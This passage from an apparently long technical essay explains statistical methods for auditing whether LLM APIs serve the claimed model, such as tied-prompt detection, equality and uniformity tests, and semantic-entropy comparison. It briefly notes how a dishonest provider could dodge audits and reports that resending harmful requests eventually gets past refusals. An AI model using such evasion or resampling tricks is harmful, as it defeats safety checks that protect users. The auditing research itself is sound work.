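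Token-DiFR requires the weights, the seed and the provider's exact sampling procedure, so customers of a closed model can't use it. Greedy requests need no seed, but a dishonest provider could run the full model only for those requests. The method also tests something narrower than whether a successor resembles an earlier model. Retraining changes the scores throughout, so a successor would probably fail the test within a few hundred tokens even if users noticed no difference.

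### Prompts where two tokens tie

Without the weights, a customer can still watch a service for changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, worked out which prompts make a small change in the weights easiest to detect from the first token of the reply. Their measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the change in the output probabilities with the random variation between samples. If only two tokens compete, their formula reduces to:

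(signal-to-noise ratio)² = *p*(1 − *p*) × δ² / *T*²

Here *p* is the probability of one of the tokens and δ is the change in the gap between their scores. If the tokens are tied, *p* is ½ at every temperature, and the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. If one token leads by a gap *d*, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly like exp(−*d*/*T*), much faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues proved the same result for any number of tokens and almost every small change in the weights.

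For example, suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01. The table shows that token's probability before and after the update for two prompts, one where it was tied with its rival and one where it already led by 1.

| Temperature | Tied prompt | Prompt with a clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 → 0.502 | 0.731 → 0.733 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 → 0.525 | 0.99995 → 0.99996 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
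| 0.001 | 0.500 → 0.99995 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

At the lowest temperature, a few samples of the tied prompt are enough to detect the update, but no practical number would be enough on the other prompt.

Ties for the most probable token would almost never occur in exact arithmetic, but Chauvin and colleagues found many in practice. They attribute these to rounding and to the same numerical noise that makes greedy outputs vary. Their method, B3IT, depends on that noise. It sends a service many very short prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples these prompts 50 times each as a reference. For each later check, it takes three new samples from each of five tied prompts and measures how far the answers have shifted from the reference. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks a tie, so the service returns the same token every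 time.

The researchers first tested B3IT on nine small models that they had altered by known amounts. They measured the probability that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. B3IT reached 0.90 at a cost equivalent to $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The test of Gao and colleagues, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of further training.

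They then searched for tied prompts on 131 commercial services, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per service, they found at least one tied prompt on 73 percent of the services. Doubling the number of prompts and including models that always reason before answering raised the share to 78 percent.

An earlier run monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Public changelogs directly confirmed only one of them, in which the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Two other changes may have been similar replacements. Because the rest are unconfirmed, the number of false alarms is unknown.

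B3IT is useful because it reacts to almost any change, including changes no user would care about, but this also makes it a poor test of resemblance between different models. A prompt that was tied on one model was hardly more likely than any other to be tied on a different model. A successor would therefore fail on its predecessor's tied prompts, whatever else the two had in common. Unchanged greedy replies on prompts where one token is clearly the most likely are only weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

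### What greedy decoding leaves out

Greedy decoding reveals which token leads but nothing about how the rest of the probability is divided, so it hides the 30 percent of unsigned invoices that model A approves when the company samples from it. Joshi and colleagues apply this point to safety testing. Suppose a fraction *q* of a model's sampled replies to a prompt are harmful, but its greedy reply is harmless. A greedy test then records no risk. Someone who samples *k* replies gets at least one harmful reply with probability:

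1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If *q* is 1 percent, 16 samples include a harmful reply about 15 percent of the time.

Joshi and colleagues present their paper as a reply to Thinking Machines. They accept identical outputs as a tool for debugging, but argue that developers should normally aim for stable output distributions and meaning. The two positions conflict less than this suggests, because a server can run batch-invariant software and still sample at any temperature, with probabilities that no longer depend on its load. The objection applies to judging a model by one greedy reply per prompt.

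The paper's tables comparing greedy with sampled failures contain simulated values, so they illustrate the argument but can't show how large the problem is. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports measurements from a small Google model run 100 times on each prompt. The model gave unsafe or otherwise faulty replies 5.5 percent of the time under greedy decoding, 6.8 percent at a temperature of 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. Sampling exposed more failures, but most of the failure rate was already visible under greedy decoding.

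Broadwater then tested four models on about 225 prompts, first with three greedy runs per prompt and then with 20 to 100 runs at each of three temperatures. Some models that scored similarly in the short test had failure rates in the long test that differed by up to a factor of two. This difference can't be attributed to greedy decoding alone, because the long test also used more runs and a different scoring rule. The number of runs matters by itself, since a prompt that fails 10 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of passing three runs in a row.

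Larsen's experiment separates the two factors better because it used five runs at every temperature. A second model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, the label changed between runs for 5 to 12 percent of the harmful requests under greedy decoding and for 13 to 24 percent at temperature 1.0. Some of these changes came from the labeling model, which occasionally gave different labels to identical texts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this explains at least 9 of the 81 changes under greedy decoding.

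More variation didn't increase compliance on average. Across the four models, full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0 percent of replies. Larsen suggests that sampling at that temperature may have made some replies too incoherent to be useful. A user who keeps resending a request can still benefit from the variation. In 454 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 runs across all temperatures produced full compliance, and Larsen estimated that such a user would typically need two tries to get it. The estimate leaves out requests for which compliance was too rare to appear in 20 runs.

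## Identical sampling distributions

Testers usually have to judge from samples whether two models have the same output distribution, but there is a proof that speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model, leaves the model's output distribution unchanged.

A large model is slow partly because it has to run once for every token it generates. It can check several guessed tokens in a single run, however, so speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess ahead. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed the method independently. The small "draft" model proposes a few tokens, and the large "target" model computes its own probabilities at the same positions. If a token *x* has probability *q*(*x*)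 in the draft model and *p*(*x*) in the target model, the software accepts it with probability:

min(1, *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token, choosing each token *x* with probability proportional to max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "tea" and "coffee". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the target model gives them 0.5 each.

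| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model's probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Target model's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of acceptance once proposed | 5/7 | 1 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Final probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The software rejects two in seven proposals of "tea", which amounts to 20 percent of all proposals. It replaces each rejected "tea" with "coffee", the only token proposed less often than its target probability, so both tokens end up with a probability of exactly 0.5.

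The same argument works for any two distributions. The probability that the draft model proposes *x* and the software accepts it is min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)), which leaves a shortfall of max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)). The total probability of a rejection equals the sum of these shortfalls, so replacements drawn in proportion to them fill each one exactly. The match holds at every position, given the text so far, and therefore for whole texts. A poor draft model makes the method slower but doesn't change the output distribution.

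Drawing the replacement from the target model's full distribution would give the wrong output distribution. In the example, "tea" would end up with probability 0.6. *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* (2025) gives a case with four equally likely outcomes in the target and only two of them in the draft. With this rule, those two would each have probability 0.375 and the other two 0.125 each.

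Leviathan and colleagues also proved that the acceptance rate in a given context is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions. In the example, the distance is 0.2 and the rate is 0.8. The average acceptance rate therefore measures how close two models are, token by token. A trivial model that looked only at the preceding token had an average acceptance rate of about 0.2 with an 11-billion-parameter translation model, so the average distance between them was about 0.8.

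Chen and colleagues used this method to make a 70-billion-parameter model run twice as fast or slightly faster. They point out that the model need not produce identical texts with and without the method, because the two procedures differ in how they use random seeds and how they round numbers. The proof establishes that both procedures sample from the same distribution, up to rounding error.

### A distribution that changed by accident

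A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in the software that runs it. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate faults in the systems that serve the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often.

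At the worst hour, InfoQ reports, 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected. We can turn this share into a limit on the change in distribution. If a service answers a share *s* of requests from a faulty distribution *R* and the rest from the intended distribution *P*, then:

TV(*P*, (1 − *s*)*P* + *sR*) = *s* × TV(*P*, *R*)

The average distance across requests in that hour was therefore at most 0.16, even if the affected outputs had nothing in common with the intended ones.

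*Anthropic*, a blog post about the faults by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations did not capture the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final answer gives full marks to a reply that makes a mistake and then corrects it. A comparison of output distributions can detect such mistakes if the tester's requests reach the faulty servers.

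### How many samples the worst case takes

Closeness testing is the problem of deciding from samples whether two distributions are equal or at least ε apart. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, found how many samples this takes when there are *k* possible outcomes and the tester knows nothing else about the distributions. Up to a constant factor, the number is:

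max(*k*^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), *k*^(1/2) / ε²)

No test can do better in the worst case. Chan and colleagues measured ε as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. Canonne and Sun (2022) state the same bound in total variation distance, since the factor of two changes only the constant.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 55,000 samples for a single token. For two tokens, *k* is the square of the vocabulary size, and the number rises to about 140 million. Each further token multiplies the number by about 2,500, so it exceeds 10¹⁷¹ at 50 tokens. These figures omit the unknown constant, so they indicate only the scale.

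The bound is for a test that is right two times out of three. By Canonne and Sun's formula, reducing the chance of error from one in three to one in a thousand less than doubles the one-token figure.

The test that Chan and colleagues devised shows where the cost comes from. Suppose token *i* appears *X*ᵢ times in one model's sample and *Y*ᵢ times in the other's. The test adds up the following quantity over all the tokens that appear:

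((*X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)² − *X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ) / (*X*ᵢ + *Y*ᵢ)

An outcome that appears only once across both samples contributes zero to the test statistic. An outcome that appears twice in the same sample contributes 1, and one that appears once in each sample contributes −1. When the models are identical, these positive and negative contributions cancel on average. The test therefore provides no information until outcomes repeat, which rarely happens when a huge number of outcomes are equally likely.

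Real text requires fewer samples because models concentrate their probability. Gao and colleagues point out that only a few tokens are plausible at most positions. If 20 tokens shared all the probability, the formula would give about 450 samples for one token instead of 55,000.

This isn't enough for long completions, because even 20 choices at each of 50 positions allow 20⁵⁰ texts. Whether a test is practical also depends on the kind of difference it has to detect. The worst case includes differences an adversary has spread over texts that almost never repeat. Compressing or retraining a model tends to shift many probabilities throughout a text, which a test can detect by comparing a few features of the completions.

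### Model Equality Testing

The test of Gao and colleagues, Model Equality Testing, compares completions position by position. In the main trials it worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia.
2. They drew 250 completions from each of two models, an average of 10 per prompt, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens each.
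3. They scored each pair of completions of the same prompt by the number of positions at which the tokens match. This scoring formula is the kernel.
4. They computed a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average score within the first model's sample, plus the average within the second's, minus twice the average between the two.
5. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with two fresh samples from the reference model. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the statistic was at least as large as the one observed. If it was below 5 percent, they declared a difference.

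The final step measures the test's noise floor directly.

For example, two tosses of a fair coin match 50 percent of the time, two tosses of a coin with 60 percent heads match 52 percent, and one toss of each coin matches 50 percent. The statistic is then 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02, which is also the sum of the squared differences in probability, 0.1² for heads and 0.1² for tails. For text, the statistic's expected value is the sum of the squared differences in probability for every token at every position.

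The expected statistic can also be zero when the two distributions differ. Suppose one model prints "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another prints "yes no" or "no yes", also with equal probability. Each word has probability ½ at each position in both models, so the expected statistic is zero, although the two models never produce the same text.

A kernel that counts only identical completions does not have this limitation, but a small sample may contain no identical completions for it to count. In trials on altered copies of five models, position-by-position matching had the highest power for a given number of samples. Its median power was 77.4 percent across several kinds of compression and a watermark. Copies with 16-bit weights were the hardest to detect.

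Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, using a learning rate so low that each step changed the weights only slightly. After 42 steps, the test could already distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time by their continuations of Wikipedia articles, a task unrelated to the fine-tuning.

The researchers also compared 13 models with one another. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the test compared characters instead of tokens, which made differences harder to detect. It still had 100 percent power for every pair outside the Llama family. Within that family, power was 75 percent for Llama 3.1 8B against the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and 76 percent for Llama 3 8B against Llama 3.1 8B, a later release of the same size.

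For the 2024 audit of commercial services, the researchers lowered the false-alarm limit to 1 percent and counted a service as deviating only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Both choices made a service less likely to fail, but 11 of the 31 still did. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Distance was only moderately related to competence, partly because two models can fail the same task in different ways. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two services accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in their accuracy gap.

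### Ranking one reply per prompt

Repeated, unusual prompts can alert a dishonest provider to an audit, just as greedy requests can. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one reply per prompt and works with ordinary user questions.

The tester must be able to run the genuine model locally. For each prompt, the tester takes one reply from the service and generates, say, 100 local replies. To score each reply, the tester finds the token's rank at each position under the genuine model, where 1 is the most probable token, and averages the logarithms of these ranks. A reply full of unlikely tokens has a high score.

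If the service's reply scores higher than 83 of the 100 local ones, its percentile is 0.83. When the service runs the genuine model, its reply is another draw from the same distribution as the local ones, so every percentile is equally likely. Over many prompts, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues considered five scoring formulas, including the log-probability of the whole reply, and chose the one that best separated models from altered versions of themselves. With the same number of requests, their test had more power than Gao and colleagues' test to detect compression, further training, hidden instructions and replacement with another model.

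The test reduces each reply to one number, so it can't distinguish between replies with equal scores. Pooling the prompts can also hide a difference. If a service's replies are unusually predictable on half the prompts and unusually surprising on the other half, the percentiles may still look evenly spread.

### Asking a model for random numbers

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use only the model's text, not its probabilities. Their method, IRIS, prompts a service for random digits or short random strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases. A classifier trained on labeled replies estimates the probability that a given reply came from the advertised model.

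If a provider has replaced the model completely, every reply provides evidence of the replacement. Zhang and colleagues proved that the probability of error then falls exponentially with the number of requests, as long as the two models' average scores differ.

A provider can also replace the model for only a share *s* of requests. The cost then depends on whether the substitute produces "tells", replies that the real model would almost never give. If a fraction *t* of the substitute's replies are tells, the number of requests needed to see at least one, with a probability of at most δ of missing them all, is:

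ln(1/δ) / (*s* × *t*)

With *s* = 0.1, *t* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 60 requests. Halving *s* doubles that to 120. Without tells, the tester has to detect a small shift in frequencies, as with a slightly biased coin, and halving *s* quadruples the number of requests.

Among pairs of commercial models, Zhang and colleagues mostly found the pattern that requires fewer requests. For the median pair at a substitution rate of 5 percent, about 64 requests gave the method a 95 percent chance of rating a diluted service as more suspicious than an honest one. At 40 percent, about 8 requests were enough. Of 272 pairings, 54 were too alike for the method, including some close relatives within the Qwen3 and GPT-4 families.

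IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same published weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in compression and low-level software. IRIS is largely insensitive to changes in temperature, which they consider irrelevant to whether a provider has swapped the model. Because temperature changes the sampling distribution, IRIS tests a somewhat looser equivalence than distributional equivalence.

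### Many legitimate ways to serve one model

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far ordinary settings can move a distribution. The tester asks a model to pick from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colors, repeats five such questions 50 times each, and compares the frequencies of the answers with stored ones. The researchers tried this on 16 current models, substituting each in turn for each of the others. Even for the hardest of the 240 pairings to tell apart, the average p-value was about 0.005.

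In later tests, the model stayed the same and only its settings changed. With a persona, a long neutral text or similar material added to its context, GPT-6 Sol failed the comparison with its own stored answers every time. DeepSeek Flash almost always failed after milder changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69 percent of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral instruction or a shorter limit on reply length.

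Providers routinely choose such settings without documenting them, so a test that treats only one configuration as genuine will wrongly flag honest providers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) changes the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that a test tries to reject. It assumes that the service matches any one of a set of legitimate configurations, rather than a single reference distribution. The set has 16 to 19 members, depending on the trial, that differ in temperature, level of compression, default instructions and repetition penalty.

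Their method runs the claimed model over each reply and computes the surprisal of every token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. The score of a reply is:

*z* = (total surprisal − expected total) / (standard deviation of the total)

A different setting tends to shift the scores of all replies together, whereas partial substitution adds individual replies that still look unusual once that shift is removed. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero, which removes most of the shift, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. The tester sets the limit on this count by simulating honest audits under each legitimate configuration and choosing a limit high enough to keep false alarms to 5 percent in every one. In the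 four main trials, the limit was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 honest services, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 percent. When they left repetition penalties out of the set, the rate for one model developer's own service rose to 27 percent in one trial.

The wider null hypothesis reduces power. Mei and colleagues adapted two tests, one by Gao and colleagues and one by Zhu and colleagues, to the same set of configurations and gave each test 200 requests. Neither ever detected a provider that replaced 10 percent of replies, whereas API-TAIL had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 such cases.

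The hardest substitute to detect was an earlier release of the same model. The next table gives API-TAIL's power, with 200 requests, when a provider claimed to serve Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with Qwen3.6-27B. The older model's replies came from two sources.

| Source and length of the older model's replies | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Outside provider, short replies | 0.33 | 0.73 |
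| Outside provider, long replies | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Developer's platform, short replies | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Developer's platform, long replies | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With long replies, the same older release was easy to detect from one source and almost impossible to detect from the other. How a company serves a model can therefore affect this test's results as much as which release it serves. These trials replaced at most a quarter of the replies, so they don't show how well the test would detect a complete replacement.

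### Why a successor should fail

A developer who presents a retrained model as the continuation of an old one should expect it to fail at this grade, as it would with B3IT and Token-DiFR. Forty-two gentle training steps on computer code changed how a model continued encyclopedia articles, and a successor typically goes through far more training. Miao and colleagues could tell apart successive versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Llama 3 8B and its later release sometimes passed as the same model with 250 samples from each, but so few samples can't establish that two distributions are equal.

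Testing is still hard when a margin is allowed. Chan and colleagues note that deciding whether two distributions are close or far apart, rather than exactly equal or far apart, takes a number of samples proportional to *k*/log *k* in the worst case, where *k* is the number of possible outcomes. The required number of samples therefore grows almost as fast as *k*.

If a successor matched its predecessor's sampling distribution over a broad enough range of contexts, the two would share a character, as far as character shows in what a model writes. But different distributions don't imply different characters. Miao and colleagues can tell two models apart because one picks a certain number or color more often, and a person could acquire such a habit without any change of character. A failed test shows that something in the output has changed, but not whether the change affects what the model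 tells people or what it decides.

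## The same answers up to paraphrase

To find out whether a change affects what a model tells people, a tester can check the original and changed models for paraphrase equivalence. This involves sorting both models' replies by meaning and comparing how probable each meaning is. The usual sorting method comes from research on detecting when a model is guessing.

### Sorting answers by meaning

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers to the same question, but different texts can also express the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. A standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is 0 if a model always gives the same output and grows as the probability spreads out. The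 entropy over the three texts is 0.94. The first two texts mean the same thing, so Kuhn and colleagues add their probabilities. This leaves two classes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.33, which they call the semantic entropy.

The test for sameness of meaning is that each answer must entail the other, so anyone who accepts one must accept both. The test takes the question into account, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

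In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question. Their program takes each answer in turn and uses a second language model to check whether it and the first member of an existing group entail each other. If they do, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. For models whose probabilities aren't available, it uses each group's share of the sample instead, which worked about as well.

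Sorting answers by meaning made entropy better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for entropy over the texts.

Semantic entropy can't show that two models agree. A model that outputs "Paris" 90 percent of the time and one that outputs "London" 90 percent of the time can have the same entropy. A tester has to compare the models class by class, using the same classes for both. The simplest way is to pool the answers from both models, group them by meaning, compute each class's share of each model's answers, and take the total variation distance between the two sets of shares.

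Small samples inflate the measured value of this distance. If two identical models each give one of two meanings with equal probability, and the tester draws ten answers from each, the measured distance is 0.18 on average. The tester can estimate this noise floor by pooling the answers, reassigning them to the two models at random many times, and checking how often the distance is at least as large as the one observed. This works because, if the models are identical, it makes no difference which of them produced which answer.

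### Where the classes break down

Whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on why someone asked. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, though the exact day probably didn't matter to the question. A lawyer checking whether a deadline had passed would need the exact day. The tester therefore has to state the purpose before sorting the answers, as with the equivalence margin.

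Long replies are harder to sort because they make many claims. If two replies cover the same ten points and agree on each independently with probability 0.9, they agree on all ten only 35 percent of the time. Replies can also differ without disagreeing. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence in a biography, it might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. They therefore split each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled short answers to those questions. A tester could put the same questions to two models. That would show whether the models agree when asked, but not whether they bring up the same things unprompted, which is part of a model's character.

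Matches between pairs of answers also may not divide the answers into classes, as in the chain of small steps from "I'd approve it" to "I'd refuse it". True entailment is transitive, and Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with only one member of each group. Transitivity can fail if an automatic judge makes mistakes, and under a looser rule it can fail even without mistakes. For the biographies, the researchers used a judge that missed some genuine matches, so they counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", but the two full dates contradict each other.

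The result then depends on which answer the program sorts first. Suppose models A and B both output "1998" half the time, but the other half of the time A outputs "1 October 1998" and B outputs "3 May 1998".

| First answer sorted | Groups | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| "1998" | All three answers together | 0 |
| "1 October 1998" | "1 October 1998" with "1998"; "3 May 1998" alone | 0.5 |
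| "3 May 1998" | "3 May 1998" with "1998"; "1 October 1998" alone | 0.5 |

Half of the answers are "1998", so if the program takes them in random order, the disagreement about the date disappears about half the time. Requiring a new answer to match every member of a group would keep the two dates apart, but which of them "1998" joins would still depend on the order. A safer method is to list the possible meanings in advance and have the judge assign each answer to exactly one. This always produces proper classes, even if the judge makes mistakes, because two answers belong together exactly when they have the same label. The list needs a category for unexpected answers.

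### What a judge's mistakes cost

Kuhn and colleagues checked their automatic judge by hand on 300 answers. It was right 92.7 percent of the time on trivia questions and 95.5 percent on questions about a supplied text. Errors at this rate make two models look more alike than they are.

Suppose a judge sorts answers into two classes and is right 90 percent of the time on each. If a model's true probability for one class is *p*, the share of its answers that the judge puts in that class is, on average:

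0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

The measured difference between two models is therefore 0.8 times the true difference. Models with true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 appear to have probabilities of 0.58 and 0.50. The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the tester needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many samples.

That figure holds when the probabilities are near one half. For rare answers, the judge's false positives outnumber the real cases. If one model gives dangerous advice 1 percent of the time and another 2 percent, the measured rates are 10.8 and 11.6 percent, and the tester needs about ten times as many samples as with a perfect judge.

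These calculations assume that the judge makes the same errors on both models. Suppose that two models each give a particular answer 90 percent of the time, but the judge is right 95 percent of the time about one model's phrasing and 85 percent of the time about the other's. The judge then reports 86 percent for one and 78 percent for the other. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain. The tester has to check the judge's accuracy by hand, separately for each model's answers.

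### Judge decoding

Engineers have built a judge into text generation. Speculative decoding preserves the large model's output distribution, but it rejects good text from the small model when the wording differs from the large model's. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) tested how much of each GPT-4o answer Llama 3.1 405B would accept under greedy decoding. Although the answers were of high quality, Llama accepted only about two tokens on average before the first rejection.

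The researchers then trained a small classifier to recognize mistakes from the large model's internal response to each token. They used 500 questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one in which they marked the mistake by hand. In judge decoding, the software accepts a token if it passes either the usual check or the classifier.

With Llama 3.1 8B proposing tokens to the 405-billion-parameter model, the average number accepted at a time rose from 6.3 to 19.7. In an optimized library, the system ran 3.9 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 1.8 times for standard speculative decoding. Benchmark scores stayed almost the same, but Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. When they left programming examples out of the classifier's training, the score on a programming benchmark fell from 86.6 to 80.4 percent, compared with 71.3 percent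 for the small model alone.

Judge decoding gives up the distributional grade for something close to paraphrase equivalence, but its classifier checks only whether text is correct, so the accepted text can differ in meaning from what the large model would have generated. When a question has several correct answers, such as which programming language to learn first, the small model's most likely answer can pass the check even if the large model would usually give another. This would shift the probabilities of different meanings toward the small model's. Benchmarks with one right answer per question can't reveal such a shift.

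### Similarity instead of classes

Testers can measure how similar two answers are instead of sorting answers into classes. An encoder is a network that turns text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

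Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, used this measure to build a test for the effect of changing the model or the prompt. They compute the similarities among the original system's answers, which reflect its ordinary variation, and the similarities between those answers and the changed system's. They then compare the two sets of similarities, using shuffling to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. If they find no significant difference, they conclude only that there is "no detectable semantic shift" under the chosen measure.

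That measure reflects topic, language, length and tone as well as meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a median similarity of about 0.11 between replies to different prompts and 0.70 to 0.72 between replies that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 percent of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In such a pair, one reply might compare time to a river and the other to a thief who steals hours. Both are short English metaphors about time, and these shared features account for much of the score. A similarity of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that two models said the same thing.

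This finding changes how to read *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some replies shared whole phrases. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues concluded that different models converge on similar ideas.

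The lower end of their range is about what pairs with different ideas score. Schaeffer and colleagues still found a real but smaller effect, since pairs of replies in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They add that nobody measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary.

Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 replies from 43 of the models in the original project. These models share a most likely meaning, which is like greedy equivalence applied to meanings instead of texts. But pooled figures can't show that each model gives the same probability to the river or to the rarer ideas. Five of the 15 newer models often replied with a menu of several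 metaphors, which the others rarely did. "Time" was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried.

### A map of 32 models

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared 32 models from six families, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to 2026 releases. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts once. The researchers embedded every answer and, for each pair of models, averaged the distance between their answers to the same prompt.

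Models released later were closer to those of other families. The correlation between release date and average distance to other families was −0.52, and it stayed between −0.52 and −0.55 with three other encoders. This is limited evidence of convergence in general. The prompts came from 13 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, where most questions have a right answer, so models would become more alike simply by making fewer mistakes. GPT-2 also strengthens the trend, because it was by far the oldest model and by far the most distant from the rest.

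Qiao and colleagues also kept an embedding for every token, instead of one per answer, and compared the two collections. The two methods ranked the 496 pairs of models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Both methods used the same encoder, which adjusts each token's embedding to the surrounding text, so the token-level measure also reflects meaning. The correlation therefore doesn't show that similar wording and similar meaning always go together. Neither method used the models' token probabilities.

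The nearest neighbor belonged to the same family for 21 of the 32 models and was a competitor's model for the other 11. A developer who shows that a successor answers similarly to its predecessor should therefore also check whether a competitor's model is just as close to the predecessor. The check needs repeated samples for each prompt, because the distances include each model's ordinary variation and a single answer can't show how large that variation is. This study used one answer per prompt, so it has no noise floor to compare its distances with.

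### Recognizing a model after paraphrase

Some researchers have found that models give similar answers, but a classifier can still tell the models apart almost perfectly. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on most of the replies, and it correctly identified the source of the rest 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

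They then had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the replies and trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts. In other trials they shuffled the words or kept only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

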